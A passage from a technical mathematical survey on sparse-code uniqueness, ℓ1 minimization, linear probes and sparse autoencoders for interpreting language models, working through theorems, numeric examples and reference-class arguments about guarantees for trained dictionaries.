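For spikes and sinusoids, Tropp compares randomizing one set with randomizing both. In d dimensions, any collection of fewer than 2√d atoms is linearly independent. If the spikes are arbitrary and the sinusoids are random, a theorem of Candès and Romberg allows a total of order d/√(log d) atoms, with a small probability of failure. If both sets are random, the total can be a fixed fraction of d, at least when d is large. Some logarithmic factor is unavoidable as long as one set is arbitrary, because that set can consist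 of spikes related to the comb.

Random supports and random signs together give a guarantee for ℓ1 minimization. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, call the combination the generic sparse model: every support of size k is equally likely, the signs are independent and fair, and the magnitudes are arbitrary. They study the *lasso*, which minimizes half the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of absolute values. Their conditions are

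μ ≤ A₀/ln N and k ≤ c₀·N/(‖A‖² ln N),

for some constants A₀ and c₀. For a tight frame, the second condition allows k up to c₀·d/ln N. Bandeira and colleagues restate the result for exact data: if μ and (k/N)‖A‖² are both at most c/ln(N/ε), then a random code of this kind is the unique ℓ1 minimizer with probability at least 1 − ε. Their signs are random points on the complex unit circle, which play the same role as random plus and minus signs.

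The coherence now only has to fall like 1/log N, which is a far weaker condition when k is large than the 1/(2k − 1) needed for all codes. Neither statement gives numerical values for its constants, but Ruetz and Schnass (2020) do in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*. For a failure rate of 1 percent with 4,096 atoms, their theorem on ℓ1 minimization requires a coherence of at most 0.0137. Any dictionary of the common size has a coherence of at least 0.0325, by the Welch bound, so none qualifies, whatever k is. These theorems establish how the permitted sparsity grows with the dimension, but they give no guarantee for an SAE on a model as small as Pythia-160M.

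Candès and Plan also show that no such theorem can cover every code, even when the coherence is low. Their counterexample works in the 64-dimensional dictionary if we remove f₆₄, the constant sinusoid. By the comb identity, the vector of 64 ones is 8 times the eight evenly spaced spikes minus 8 times the seven remaining sinusoids. This code has 15 atoms, and its absolute values sum to 120. Using all 64 spikes instead takes more atoms, but the sum is only 64. The vector of ones is a valid certificate h for this second code, since it has inner product 1 with every spike and 0 with every remaining sinusoid. So ℓ1 minimization returns the 64 spikes. In their noisy version with 256 dimensions, the lasso selects 256 atoms when 24 would be enough.

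### What random values gain

The sparsest code can be unique for almost all values of its nonzero entries even when the support and signs are fixed. Suppose that any k + 1 atoms of the dictionary are linearly independent, and fix any support S of size k. Then for almost every choice of values on S, the resulting code is the only one with at most k nonzero entries that represents its vector.

To prove this, let T be any other set of at most k atoms. The span of S has dimension k, so if the span of T contained it, the two spans would be equal and T would have exactly k atoms. T would then include an atom outside S that lies in the span of S. Together with S, this atom would form a dependent set of k + 1 atoms, which contradicts the assumption. The two spans therefore meet in a subspace of dimension less than k, so the codes on S whose vectors also have a code on T form a set of zero volume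 in the k-dimensional space of values. There are only finitely many sets T, so the union of these sets of codes also has zero volume.

The number of competitors doesn't matter. At the common size with k = 40 there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶, but together they have zero volume, so values drawn from any joint probability density avoid them with probability 1. The density can be restricted to positive values, so the result applies unchanged to the non-negative codes of SAEs.

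Tropp proved a version of this theorem for well-conditioned supports that also satisfy μ²k < 1/2. These conditions are used only to show that no outside atom lies in the span of S, which follows directly if every set of k + 1 atoms is independent. For a typical Gaussian dictionary, whose coherence is about 0.19, the condition μ²k < 1/2 holds only up to k = 13. If the 4,096 atoms are in general position, any 768 of them are independent, so the direct argument works up to k = 767. The spark theorem guarantees uniqueness for every code only up to k = 384, so excluding a zero-volume set of values almost doubles the limit.

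In the dictionary of spikes and sinusoids, any 15 atoms are independent, so almost all values on every support of size k ≤ 14 give a unique code. That limit of 14 is twice the largest k for which every code is unique. For the eight evenly spaced spikes, the exceptions form eight lines in an eight-dimensional space. The case k = 15 shows why the theorem needs k + 1 independent atoms. Let S contain 15 of the 16 atoms in the comb identity. The remaining atom lies in the span of S, so for any values on S, it can replace one of the 15 atoms once we adjust the other coefficients. No code on S is therefore unique.

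The theorem gives no method for finding the code. In a Gaussian dictionary, ℓ1 minimization recovers typical codes only up to the weak threshold, which is far below k = 767.

### Why noise weakens the result about values

The set of codes with competitors has zero volume only if reconstruction must be exact. If two codes count as equivalent whenever both reconstruct y to within a tolerance ε, the competitors of a code on S include codes on every other support whose atoms have a span that passes within ε of y. Such supports exist with positive probability.

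Suppose the comb's eight evenly spaced spikes have independent random values between 0.5 and 1.5. With probability 1, no other code with eight atoms gives exactly the same y. The best approximation of y by the eight sinusoids replaces each value with the mean of all eight, which on average leaves about 7 percent of the squared length of y unexplained. For an SAE that leaves 10 percent unexplained, the spikes and the sinusoids would typically be equally acceptable.

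As the tolerance shrinks, this particular confusion disappears quickly. The span of the spikes and the span of the sinusoids share only one line, so seven independent deviations from it must all be small at once. Halving a small tolerance therefore divides the probability by about 2⁷ = 128. Supports that differ by a single atom are harder to rule out. If an outside atom a_j replaces the active atom aᵢ, the smallest possible error is

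|xᵢ| · (distance from aᵢ to the span of a_j and the other active atoms).

This is small if the value xᵢ is small or if a_j is nearly parallel to aᵢ. Only one number has to be small, so halving the tolerance halves the probability. An exchange of r atoms in general position requires r small numbers, so its probability falls like ε^r. Exchanges of one atom therefore cause most near-misses at small tolerances.

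Suppose that 40 active atoms are nearly perpendicular and their values are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. The vector y has a length of about 9. With a tolerance of 0.01, about a tenth of a percent of that length, the probability that at least one value is below the tolerance is 33 percent. Any of the 4,056 outside atoms can then replace that atom, because removing it changes the reconstruction by less than the tolerance. The probability that two values are small enough for both atoms to be replaced is only about 6 percent.

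When the allowed error is as large as an SAE's, decompositions that exchange several atoms also fit. For example, if 40 perpendicular atoms have equal values, leaving out any four loses exactly 10 percent of the squared length. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to exchange four atoms, compared with 162,240 ways to exchange one.

One remedy is to require every active value to be clearly larger than the noise. Candès and Plan's model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of y. Under the conditions of the generic sparse model, the lasso finds exactly the right support and signs with high probability if every nonzero value exceeds 8σ√(2 ln N). At the common size, this threshold is about 33σ, which is more than the noise vector's typical length of about 28σ. With 40 active atoms, noise could then account for at most about 2 percent of the squared length of y. Candès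 and Plan note that stronger conditions on coherence and sparsity would bring the threshold close to σ√(2 ln N), or about 4σ, which would raise the maximum noise share to about half. Both versions assume that the noise is independent of the code, whereas an SAE's reconstruction error depends on the activation vector being reconstructed.

The lasso can miss even large coefficients when two nearly parallel atoms are active with opposite signs. Candès and Plan build a dictionary from n/2 pairs of atoms, where the two atoms in each pair have an inner product of 1 − η. Each atom is active with a small probability, and its coefficient is then 1/η or −1/η. If both atoms in a pair are active with opposite signs, their contributions almost cancel, and the lasso will probably set both coefficients to zero. As n grows, the probability that at least one such pair occurs approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent.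 A condition on coherence is therefore necessary even for typical codes with random supports and signs.

### Features that occur together

Real signals rarely have uniformly random supports. Bandeira and colleagues conclude that a random support is hard to justify for real data, citing the large wavelet coefficients of photographs, which cluster along edges and form tree-like patterns. The comb is another example. Eight randomly placed spikes are evenly spaced about once in 550 million draws, but a source that clicks at regular intervals can produce that pattern every time.

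Ruetz and Schnass relax one part of the assumption by letting each atom i have its own probability pᵢ of being active. In their theorems, the main quantity is the largest value over all atoms a_j of

Σ pᵢ⟨aᵢ, a_j⟩², summed over i ≠ j.

The more often an atom is active, the smaller its inner products with the others need to be. An experiment tests this on 64 × 64 patches of a photograph, whose coarse wavelets are active far more often than the fine ones. It compares two matrices that each measure 512 frequencies, one chosen uniformly and the other favouring some frequencies. The non-uniform matrix has the higher coherence, 0.98 against 0.89, but the square root of its weighted sum is 0.84, against 3.80 for the uniform one. ℓ1 minimization gives a mean squared error of 0.06 with the non-uniform matrix and 0.18 with the uniform one. The weighted sum, unlike the coherence, therefore correctly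 predicts which matrix does better, although both are far outside the range where the theorem applies.

This model handles common and rare features, but not features that tend to appear together, because each atom is active independently of the others apart from the fixed total of k. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, adds one kind of dependence by rejecting every support that contains two atoms with an inner product above a chosen cutoff. The remaining supports are well conditioned with high probability as long as their expected size is at most of order d/log N, even if the full dictionary contains nearly parallel atoms. This fits an SAE in which near-duplicates never fire on the same input. But the theorem covers only the atoms inside the support, so it doesn't rule out swapping an active atom for its inactive near-duplicate.

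*Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression* (2013) studies atoms that are selected together. The atoms belong to fixed blocks, and a random draw selects whole blocks. Most selections are well conditioned if the dictionary meets requirements that can be checked in polynomial time, and the operator norm matters more than the coherence between individual columns. Features of a language model are grouped less rigidly, since a feature for numbers may occur with code in one text and with dates in another.

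A guarantee that covers almost all supports may not cover the ones that occur. Suppose that 4,096 features form 1,024 groups of four and that each activation vector involves ten whole groups. Only about 3 × 10²³ of the 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports can then occur. Recovery with a given dictionary could succeed for all but a fraction 10⁻²⁹ of possible supports and still fail for every one that occurs, because these make up only about 10⁻⁷³ of the total. Grouping alone does not make such failures likely, however. If someone fixes the groups first and then draws a Gaussian dictionary, each of these supports, with all signs plus, fails with probability below 10⁻²⁹. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is below about 3 in a million. Failures become a concern when the directions of the atoms are related to the groups.

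In SAEs, supports do seem to be related to the inner products between atoms. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li and co-authors grouped SAE features by how often they fire together. They report that these groups also cluster in space far more than they would if the geometry were random, with features for mathematics and code forming one such region. This contradicts the assumption that supports and inner products are unrelated, but it doesn't show that ℓ1 minimization fails on such codes.

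The relation matters more for SAE codes because their signs are all plus, so any cancellation has to come from the inner products themselves. Under uniformly random supports, the inner products of an outside atom a_j with the k active atoms add up, on average, to k/N times the sum of its inner products with all other atoms. If the dictionary's atoms point in balanced directions, this average is close to zero, and random supports can provide much of the cancellation that random signs would. If the active atoms belong to one topic and all have small positive inner products with a_j, these add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example with forty perpendicular atoms, an inner product of 1/40 with each was enough to make the least-squares h fail.

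Only the theorem about values still applies when features co-occur, since it holds on every support. But it requires the values to vary freely. If the four features in each of ten groups always rise and fall in fixed proportion, ten numbers determine all forty values. The possible codes then form a ten-dimensional set within a forty-dimensional space. This set has zero volume, so the theorem allows every code in it to be an exception. In the comb, for example, if one loudness governs all eight clicks, their values are always equal, and the eight sinusoids always reproduce the clicks.

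## Reading features out linearly: worst-case and typical-case bounds for language models

Finding a sparse code can require an optimization even when the code is unique, but the next layer of a language model runs no such optimization. Each of its neurons takes an inner product with the activation vector y, adds an offset and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Researchers often read features in nearly the same way, with a *linear probe*, a vector whose inner product with y should equal the value of one feature. Two papers from 2026 study how many dimensions a model needs for such probes to read all its features. One requires the probes to work on every sparse code, the other on a code fixed in advance, and the resulting dimensions differ by roughly a factor of k.

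Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that people often conflate. *Linear representation* means that y = Ax. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature i also has a probe bᵢ with |⟨bᵢ, y⟩ − xᵢ| < ε. The probe need not equal the atom aᵢ. They look for the smallest d at which some dictionary and some set of probes satisfy this bound for every k-sparse code x with values between −1 and 1.

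### Every sparse code at once

The reading of probe i is

⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ xⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the other active atoms j.

The sum is the *interference*. In the worst case, all k active atoms push the reading in the same direction.

For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use each atom as its own probe. If the inner product of every two distinct atoms has magnitude below μ = ε/k, then any k of these inner products sum to less than ε in magnitude. They choose each entry of the dictionary at random from ±1/√d. By Hoeffding's inequality, the inner product of a given pair then exceeds μ in magnitude with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), and a union bound over all pairs shows that d of order (k²/ε²)·log N is enough. For fixed k and ε, the number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with d.

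The construction doesn't help at the common size. Let ε = 0.5, so that a threshold at 0.5 separates features of value 1 from inactive ones. With k = 40, the inner products must be below 0.0125, but the coherence is at least 0.0325 by the Welch bound. To get below 0.0125 with a failure probability of 1 percent, the random construction needs about 272,000 dimensions, though 4,096 are enough to make all the atoms perpendicular.

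The coherence of a dictionary's atoms doesn't determine how accurate its probes can be, as a simplified version of another construction by Garg and colleagues shows. We start with any dictionary that has accurate probes and add two dimensions. We then add three times the first new axis to every atom, and three times the second to every probe. The readings don't change, because the two axes are perpendicular. But once we rescale the atoms to length one, almost any two of them have an inner product of about 0.9. A dictionary can therefore fail the coherence test at k = 2 and still have accurate probes. For the probes to be accurate, each one's inner product with the *other* atoms has to be small.

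Their lower bound on d is of order (k²/log k)·log(N/k) for every choice of dictionary and probes. The inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an N × N matrix M with rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. The identity matrix has rank N, so a matrix of much lower rank can't be too close to it. A lemma by Noga Alon makes this precise. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are below η in absolute value, with η between 1/√n and 1/2, then its rank is at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)).

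With η = ε/k, the lemma guarantees only one large entry of M, and one interfering pair causes little error. So Garg and colleagues apply the lemma to every group of about N/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result on graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other atoms. At least k of these responses have the same sign. Activating only k atoms whose responses share a sign pushes the probe's reading of its own, inactive feature beyond ε.

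The lower bound applies only when ε > k^(3/2)·√5/√N, and the right-hand side is 8.8 at the common size. A probe that always reads zero already achieves an error of 1, so the theorem excludes nothing here. For ε = 0.5 and k = 40, the bound applies only above about 1.3 million atoms. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they have k of order log N in mind, and ln 4096 is only 8.3.

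A cruder count does give an answer at this size, and it also covers thresholds. Suppose each feature has a probe and a threshold t, and for every 40-sparse code with entries 0 and 1, the reading exceeds t exactly when the feature is active. We can scale each probe so that its inner product with its own atom is 1. The reading must stay at or below t when the 40 other atoms with the largest positive responses are active. It must exceed t when the feature is active together with the 39 atoms that have the most negative responses. The absolute values of these 79 responses therefore sum to less than 1, which limits the sum of the squares of all 4,095 responses to 4095/39² ≈ 2.7. But M has ones on the diagonal and rank at most 768, so by the argument behind the Welch bound, this sum of squares is at least N/d − 1 ≈ 4.3 for the average probe. This exceeds 2.7, so at least one probe must misread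 some code.

This holds for every dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, including trained ones. Reading all 40-sparse codes would take at least 1,110 dimensions, and 768 are already too few for k = 32. The result also applies to an SAE encoder with a ReLU, since adding an offset and then applying an increasing function amounts to thresholding the reading. Garg and colleagues prove the corresponding asymptotic bound, again of order (k²/log k)·log(N/k). They state it for k below √N, but their proof applies Alon's lemma to the smaller groups, where the lemma's condition requires about 258,000 atoms at k = 40. Neither argument covers a TopK encoder, because its cut-off changes with the input.

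### One support fixed before the draw

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), a single-author preprint, changes the order of the choices: it fixes the support first, then draws the atoms as independent random directions. The values may follow any distribution that is independent of the dictionary and keeps their absolute values at or below 1. Each atom is its own probe.

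The bound follows from a version of Hoeffding's inequality with explicit constants. For an inactive feature i, the interference is I = Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the k active atoms. Hold aᵢ and the code fixed. The inner products ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ are then independent and symmetric around zero, with variance 1/d. Vompa computes their moments and finds that the average of e^(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) is at most e^(λ²/(2d)), the value for a Gaussian variable with the same variance. Independence lets us multiply these averages, so the average of e^(λI) is at most e^(λ²k/(2d)). Markov's inequality bounds the probability that I ≥ t by e^(−λt + λ²k/(2d)) for every positive λ. The best choice is λ = dt/k, and counting both signs gives

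P(|I| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2k)).

An active feature has only k − 1 others interfering with it, so the same bound holds. A union bound over all N features shows that every reading is accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2N/δ).

The dependence on k is now linear instead of quadratic because the inner products partly cancel. Forty inner products of typical size 1/√d add up to 40/√d if they all have the same sign, but only to about √40/√d if their signs are random. The signs are random because the atoms point in random directions, so the cancellation also occurs for non-negative codes. The two guarantees differ by a factor that grows with k, as they do for greedy selection. For ℓ1 minimization with Gaussian matrices, they differ only by a bounded factor.

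At the common size, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the condition requires 4,357 dimensions, which is again more than the number of atoms. Treating the interference as exactly Gaussian only lowers the figure to about 3,550, so Hoeffding's inequality is not the main reason it is so high. With 768 dimensions, the guarantee covers codes with up to seven active atoms. These figures assume that y = Ax exactly. If noise may use up half of the tolerance, the interference has to stay below 0.25 and the required dimension quadruples.

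Vompa checked the Gaussian estimate in simulations of up to 4,096 atoms, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each combination of these values. The estimated failure rate approaches the observed one as failures become rare.

The failure probability δ is taken jointly over random draws of the dictionary, the code and the noise. By the averaging argument from the first section, δ = 0.01 means that at least 90 percent of random dictionaries read more than 90 percent of codes correctly. This doesn't guarantee that a given SAE decoder is among them. The derivation assumes that atoms and code are independent when it multiplies averages, and training an SAE on the activations removes that independence. Vompa acknowledges that the theorem's uniformly distributed directions are not guaranteed in real models and calls the link to language models speculative.

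### Wrong readings of a unique code

Suppose that forty features have the value 1 and that a Gaussian dictionary of the common size is drawn after the code is fixed. The reading of an inactive feature is then approximately Gaussian with standard deviation √(40/768) ≈ 0.23. Of the 4,056 inactive features, about 115 have a reading above 0.5 in absolute value, and about 58 of these readings are positive.

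| Method, with the dictionary known | Active features found | Inactive features reported |
|---|---|---|
| Inner products, keep readings above 0.5 | 39 or 40 | about 58 |
| Inner products, keep the 40 largest | about 36 | about 4 |
| ℓ1 minimization | 40 | 0 |

Donoho and Tanner's thresholds put the last row's probability of failure below 10⁻²⁹, and the code is the only one for y with so few nonzero entries. The wrong readings in the first two rows therefore come from the method of reading, not from a second code.

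Uniform linear accessibility does imply uniqueness, so it is the stronger property. Suppose probes read every k-sparse code with error less than ε, where ε ≤ 1/2, but two different k-sparse codes gave the same vector. As in the proof of the spark theorem, we could split their difference into two k-sparse codes u and v with no shared positions and Au = Av. We can scale both by the same factor so that their largest entry in absolute value is 1 or −1, and assume this entry is uᵢ. The probe for feature i gives the same reading on u and v because Au = Av. That reading would have to be less than 1/2 away from both uᵢ and vᵢ = 0, which is impossible because |uᵢ| = 1.

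Linear readout does poorly on average too, even with the best possible probes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a rank argument for features whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as with uniformly random supports and signs. Any linear readout then leaves at least (N − d)/N of the variance unexplained, which is 81 percent at the common size. If the atoms are used as the probes, the mean squared error is at least 4.3 times the variance, so always predicting zero would be more accurate by this measure. Keeping the 40 largest readings works much better than you would expect from these figures because active features are rare and their values are large compared with the typical interference.

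Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the difference in growth with a million features, of which 100 are active. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery 20,000, and note that a typical model has 4,096. Both estimates set the unknown constants in the bounds to 1. The nonlinear estimate is too low for ℓ1 minimization. By the formula for the statistical dimension, that method needs about 1,310 dimensions even for one fixed code, which is still fewer than the typical model has.

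They also analyse a case with three features in a plane. In a version with unit vectors, the atoms are the three directions at 120 degrees to each other from the section on coherence, and two features are active at a time, with values between 0 and 1. These codes are unique among non-negative 2-sparse codes, since a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 is the only linear dependency. A probe that reads x₁ correctly whenever features 1 and 2 are active must be perpendicular to a₂ and have inner product 1 with a₁, so its inner product with a₃ is −1. When features 2 and 3 are active, it reads −x₃, and a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies x₁ as low. When features 1 and 3 are active, it reads x₁ − x₃. If the values are uniformly distributed, the threshold then misses three quarters of the cases where x₁ exceeds 0.5, and testing the probe only on the other two pairs would not reveal these errors.

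### Combinations withheld from training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the same principle, which is relevant to whether a guarantee for *most* supports is enough in practice. They draw a Gaussian dictionary and generate codes with k active features, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The task is to tell whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list. When feature 1 is inactive, the other features occur in any combination. In the test data, feature 1 occurs only with features from the second half, so the combinations are new even though every feature appeared in training.

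For N = 100 and k = 10, the withheld combinations make up about one in 6,900 of all possible supports, so a guarantee that covered 99.9 percent of supports could still exclude every withheld combination. At the common size, the same split would withhold about 1.5 supports in 10¹⁴.

All supports are equally hard before a Gaussian dictionary is drawn, so the withheld ones are not intrinsically harder. Given the true dictionary, FISTA, which solves the lasso separately for each vector, reaches about 97 percent accuracy on the withheld supports, at sizes from 50 to 10,000 features. This roughly matches theory. In the runs with N = 100, k = 10 and d = 47, ℓ1 minimization should need only about 33 of the 47 dimensions for a typical code.

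Methods that learn from the training data do worse. With the same N, k and d, a linear probe on y reaches 68 percent on the new combinations, where guessing gives about 50, and a classifier on SAE codes scores lower than the probe. A method that learns a dictionary by alternating between the lasso and dictionary updates reaches 88 percent with at least a thousand training examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also match each learned feature to a true one and average the correlations. For ReLU and TopK SAEs, this average levels off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, whereas the alternating method reaches about 0.98 with a thousand.

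An SAE could fail because its encoder infers the codes badly or because its atoms are wrong. To separate the two causes, they kept each trained decoder and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This barely helped for most types of SAE, and they conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. TopK at N = 100 is an exception. Its atoms are nearly right, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones, but only about half of the features its encoder activates are truly active. With the same atoms, FISTA brings the average correlation on new combinations to 0.87, so in this case the atoms largely suffice to recover the codes and the failure lies in the encoder.

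A more powerful encoder doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. It reconstructed the codes of the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it had learned to choose among the familiar supports, and it assigned every vector from the new pair to one of them. The linear limits of the previous sections can't explain this failure, since the encoder is no longer linear.

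Iterative encoders are another possible remedy, with mixed results so far. Vompa adds up to 16 rounds of correction to a TopK encoder. On activations from CLIP, an image model, this raises the share of variance explained from 70 to 76 percent. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share stays at 99.9 percent, and putting the reconstructions back into the model increases its prediction loss by 0.13, compared with 0.10 for plain TopK and 0.04 for an SAE built on matching pursuit. These results measure only reconstruction, which can be good even when the code is wrong.

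On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well simple classifiers work on the different codes. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, the alternating method averages 95.8 percent, raw activations 95.6 and TopK SAE codes 94.6. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the alternating method leads by 0.17 percentage points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Each task's training and test texts come from the same distribution, and there is no public natural-language benchmark with known combinations of concepts held out. Nobody has tested whether SAEs on language models fail on new combinations as they do on synthetic data.

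## From a probability to one vector already in hand

Once the dictionary A and the vector y are fixed, nothing in y = Ax is random. The code x is either unique or not in each of the three senses from the first section, and a non-uniform theorem does not determine which. The theorem's probability describes the procedure that produced A and y, such as drawing a Gaussian dictionary after fixing the code.

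Confidence intervals work the same way. A method for computing 95 percent intervals gives an interval containing the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples. Once computed, an interval, say from 3.1 to 4.7, either contains the true value or doesn't. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced these intervals in 1937, insisted that the 95 percent describes the method and is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

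### What a rate implies about one case

A rate is enough to support claims about averages over a population. If 99 percent of the vectors from some source have a unique code under A, then non-unique codes can distort the measured frequency of a feature by at most one percentage point.

There is a good case for going further and applying the probability to a single vector. Suppose all we know about a pair is that a procedure with a 99 percent success rate produced it. Betting 98 units to win 2 that each such code is unique is profitable in the long run, and we have no reason to think this pair is a worse bet than the others. David Lewis's Principal Principle (1980) makes this a general rule: our confidence in an outcome should equal its known chance, unless we have information about the outcome that bypasses the chance. We reason the same way when we trust a medical test with a known error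 rate. For ℓ1 minimization with a Gaussian dictionary of the common size and a 40-sparse code fixed beforehand, the failure probability is below 10⁻²⁹, so if the computer returns a wrong code, a programming error is a far more likely cause than an unlucky draw.

The argument depends on the words "all we know". Suppose two independent measurements each fall uniformly within half a unit of an unknown number θ. The interval between them contains θ half the time. If they lie more than half a unit apart, they must be on opposite sides of θ, so the interval contains it. If they nearly coincide, it almost certainly doesn't. The 50 percent rate is correct for the method, but anyone who has seen the two measurements should usually ignore it.

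Codes have the same problem. In the 64-dimensional dictionary of spikes and sinusoids, the code with eight evenly spaced spikes of value 1 is not unique, but it belongs to three populations with low failure rates: 8 in 4.4 billion for random positions, 4 in 256 for random signs, and zero for random positive values. John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual belongs to many classes with different rates. Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here contains only this code, and we can't know its failure rate without already knowing whether the code is unique.

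The candidate classes for an activation vector include all positions in a large body of text, all positions in computer code, and all positions where a particular feature is active. A method can succeed on 99 percent of the vectors in the whole text and still fail on every vector in a class that makes up 1 percent of it. One reason to expect such classes is that some features occur together.

The rate still has some value despite this objection, but anyone who applies it to y has to argue that no known property of y is associated with failure. That argument is fairly strong if the rate is about the same in every class that people can think of and measure. A uniform guarantee avoids the difficulty because the rate is then 100 percent in every class.

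### A vector built from a dependency

A result that holds with probability one can still fail for a given vector, as a small Gaussian dictionary shows. With N = 50 atoms in d = 20 dimensions, the atoms are almost surely in general position, so the spark is 21 and every code with up to ten nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one. This guarantee no longer holds at k = 11 nonzero entries, but the theorem about random values still applies, so random coefficients on any 11 atoms are almost surely the only code of the resulting vector with at most 11 nonzero entries.

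Now take the first 21 atoms. Solving 20 linear equations gives coefficients, not all zero, with

u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + u₂₁a₂₁ = 0.

None of them is zero, because otherwise 20 or fewer atoms would be dependent. Moving ten terms to the other side, as in the proof of the spark theorem, gives

y = u₁a₁ + … + u₁₁a₁₁ = −u₁₂a₁₂ − … − u₂₁a₂₁.

The vector y has two codes with no atoms in common, one with 11 nonzero entries and one with 10, so the 11-sparse code is not the sparsest.

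There are many such vectors. There are about 6.7 × 10¹³ sets of 21 atoms, and the relation among the atoms in each set can be split into 11 and 10 terms in 352,716 ways. For codes on the first 11 atoms, each choice of ten other atoms gives one line of codes that have a competitor, about 636 million lines in all. These lines still have zero volume in the 11-dimensional space of codes on those atoms. Competitors with 11 atoms add planes, which also have zero volume.

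Requiring non-negative codes doesn't prevent this. Negating a Gaussian atom leaves its distribution unchanged, so the signs of the 21 coefficients behave like coin flips. In about 34 percent of the relations, 11 coefficients have one sign and ten have the other. Moving the negative terms of such a relation to the other side gives a vector with two non-negative codes.

The theorem about random values holds for this dictionary, and y does not contradict it, because the probability of zero applies to coefficients chosen without using A, and we computed these from A. Someone who receives y and its 11-sparse code without knowing how we computed the coefficients will see 11 ordinary atoms with ordinary coefficients.

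In a Gaussian dictionary of the common size, the smallest dependent sets have 769 atoms, so the same construction gives codes with 385 and 384 active atoms, far more than 40. Trained decoders may have much smaller dependent sets, and one with at most 80 atoms would be enough to give the same vector two 40-sparse codes.

Donoho and Tanner describe an application that shows how much it matters whether errors are chosen with knowledge of A. A sender encodes a message as N numbers, chosen so that A maps every undamaged transmission to zero. If an error vector z changes k of the numbers, the receiver applies A to the received vector to get Az, finds z by ℓ1 minimization and subtracts it. With N = 4096 and d = 768, each transmission carries 3,328 message numbers. If the positions and signs of the errors are random and independent of A, the weak threshold applies, and the receiver can correct about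 182 errors, even if an opponent controls their sizes. If an opponent who knows both A and the message places the errors, the strong threshold applies, and the limit drops to about 45.

### Activations and the dictionary trained on them

A "for each" theorem assumes that the atoms are drawn independently of the code. This assumption can fail for an SAE even though nobody chooses activation vectors adversarially, because training adjusts the atoms until the training activations have accurate sparse codes.

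If 4,096 training activations in general position are each scaled to length one and used as the atoms, each of these activations has a code with a single nonzero entry. By the spark theorem, that code is its unique sparsest one. A new vector unrelated to the atoms typically has no code with fewer than 768 nonzero entries, so perfect results on the training vectors imply nothing about other vectors. Actual SAEs train on far more vectors than they have atoms, so they cannot memorize them all this way. But their atoms are still fitted to the training vectors, so a success rate measured on those vectors may be higher than the rate on new ones.

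*Held-out* activations, which come from the same kind of text but are not used in training, remove this bias. Training fixes A before we draw them, so they fit the "for most codes" form of guarantee, with real text as the source of randomness. If we could test uniqueness for 1,000 independent held-out vectors and found no failures, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Neighbouring words in a document share much of their content, so 1,000 positions from a few documents would give much weaker evidence. A researcher who trains twenty SAEs and keeps the one with the best held-out results has used those vectors to choose the dictionary, and needs fresh ones for the final estimate.

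The "for each" theorems don't apply to a trained decoder, even on held-out data. They require atoms drawn without regard to the *kind* of vector they will represent, and atoms learned from English text are related to new English text too. A failure probability calculated for Gaussian atoms, such as 10⁻²⁹, therefore doesn't carry over to the trained decoder, whose failure rate has to be measured.

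Choosing which examples to examine can also introduce dependence after training. To find out what a feature represents, researchers often look at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Suppose that the dictionary is Gaussian and of the common size, each code has forty entries equal to 1, and one feature is active in ten of a million vectors. As in the previous section, we read the feature by taking the inner product of y with its atom. When the feature is inactive, the reading is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.23, so it exceeds 1 only about six times in a million. Of the ten vectors with the feature, about five have a reading above 1. So more than half of the vectors with a reading above 1 lack the feature, even though such a misreading is extremely rare for a vector picked at random.

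The same selection picks out codes whose uniqueness is harder to prove. If the forty active atoms are perpendicular, the least-squares candidate for the dual certificate h is their sum, which is y itself. An inactive atom's reading is then its inner product with the candidate, which must stay below 1 for the candidate to work. Gaussian atoms are only nearly perpendicular, so this match is approximate, but the candidate will still fail for most of the six misread vectors, compared with about 8 percent of random codes. ℓ1 minimization still recovers these six because the uniform guarantee for Gaussian dictionaries of this size ensures that another h works. A trained decoder has no such guarantee, so the success rate measured on random vectors may be far higher than the rate among the strongest examples. One would have to measure the rate among those examples, or else choose examples at random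 from all vectors on which the feature fires.

### Inputs that depend on earlier answers

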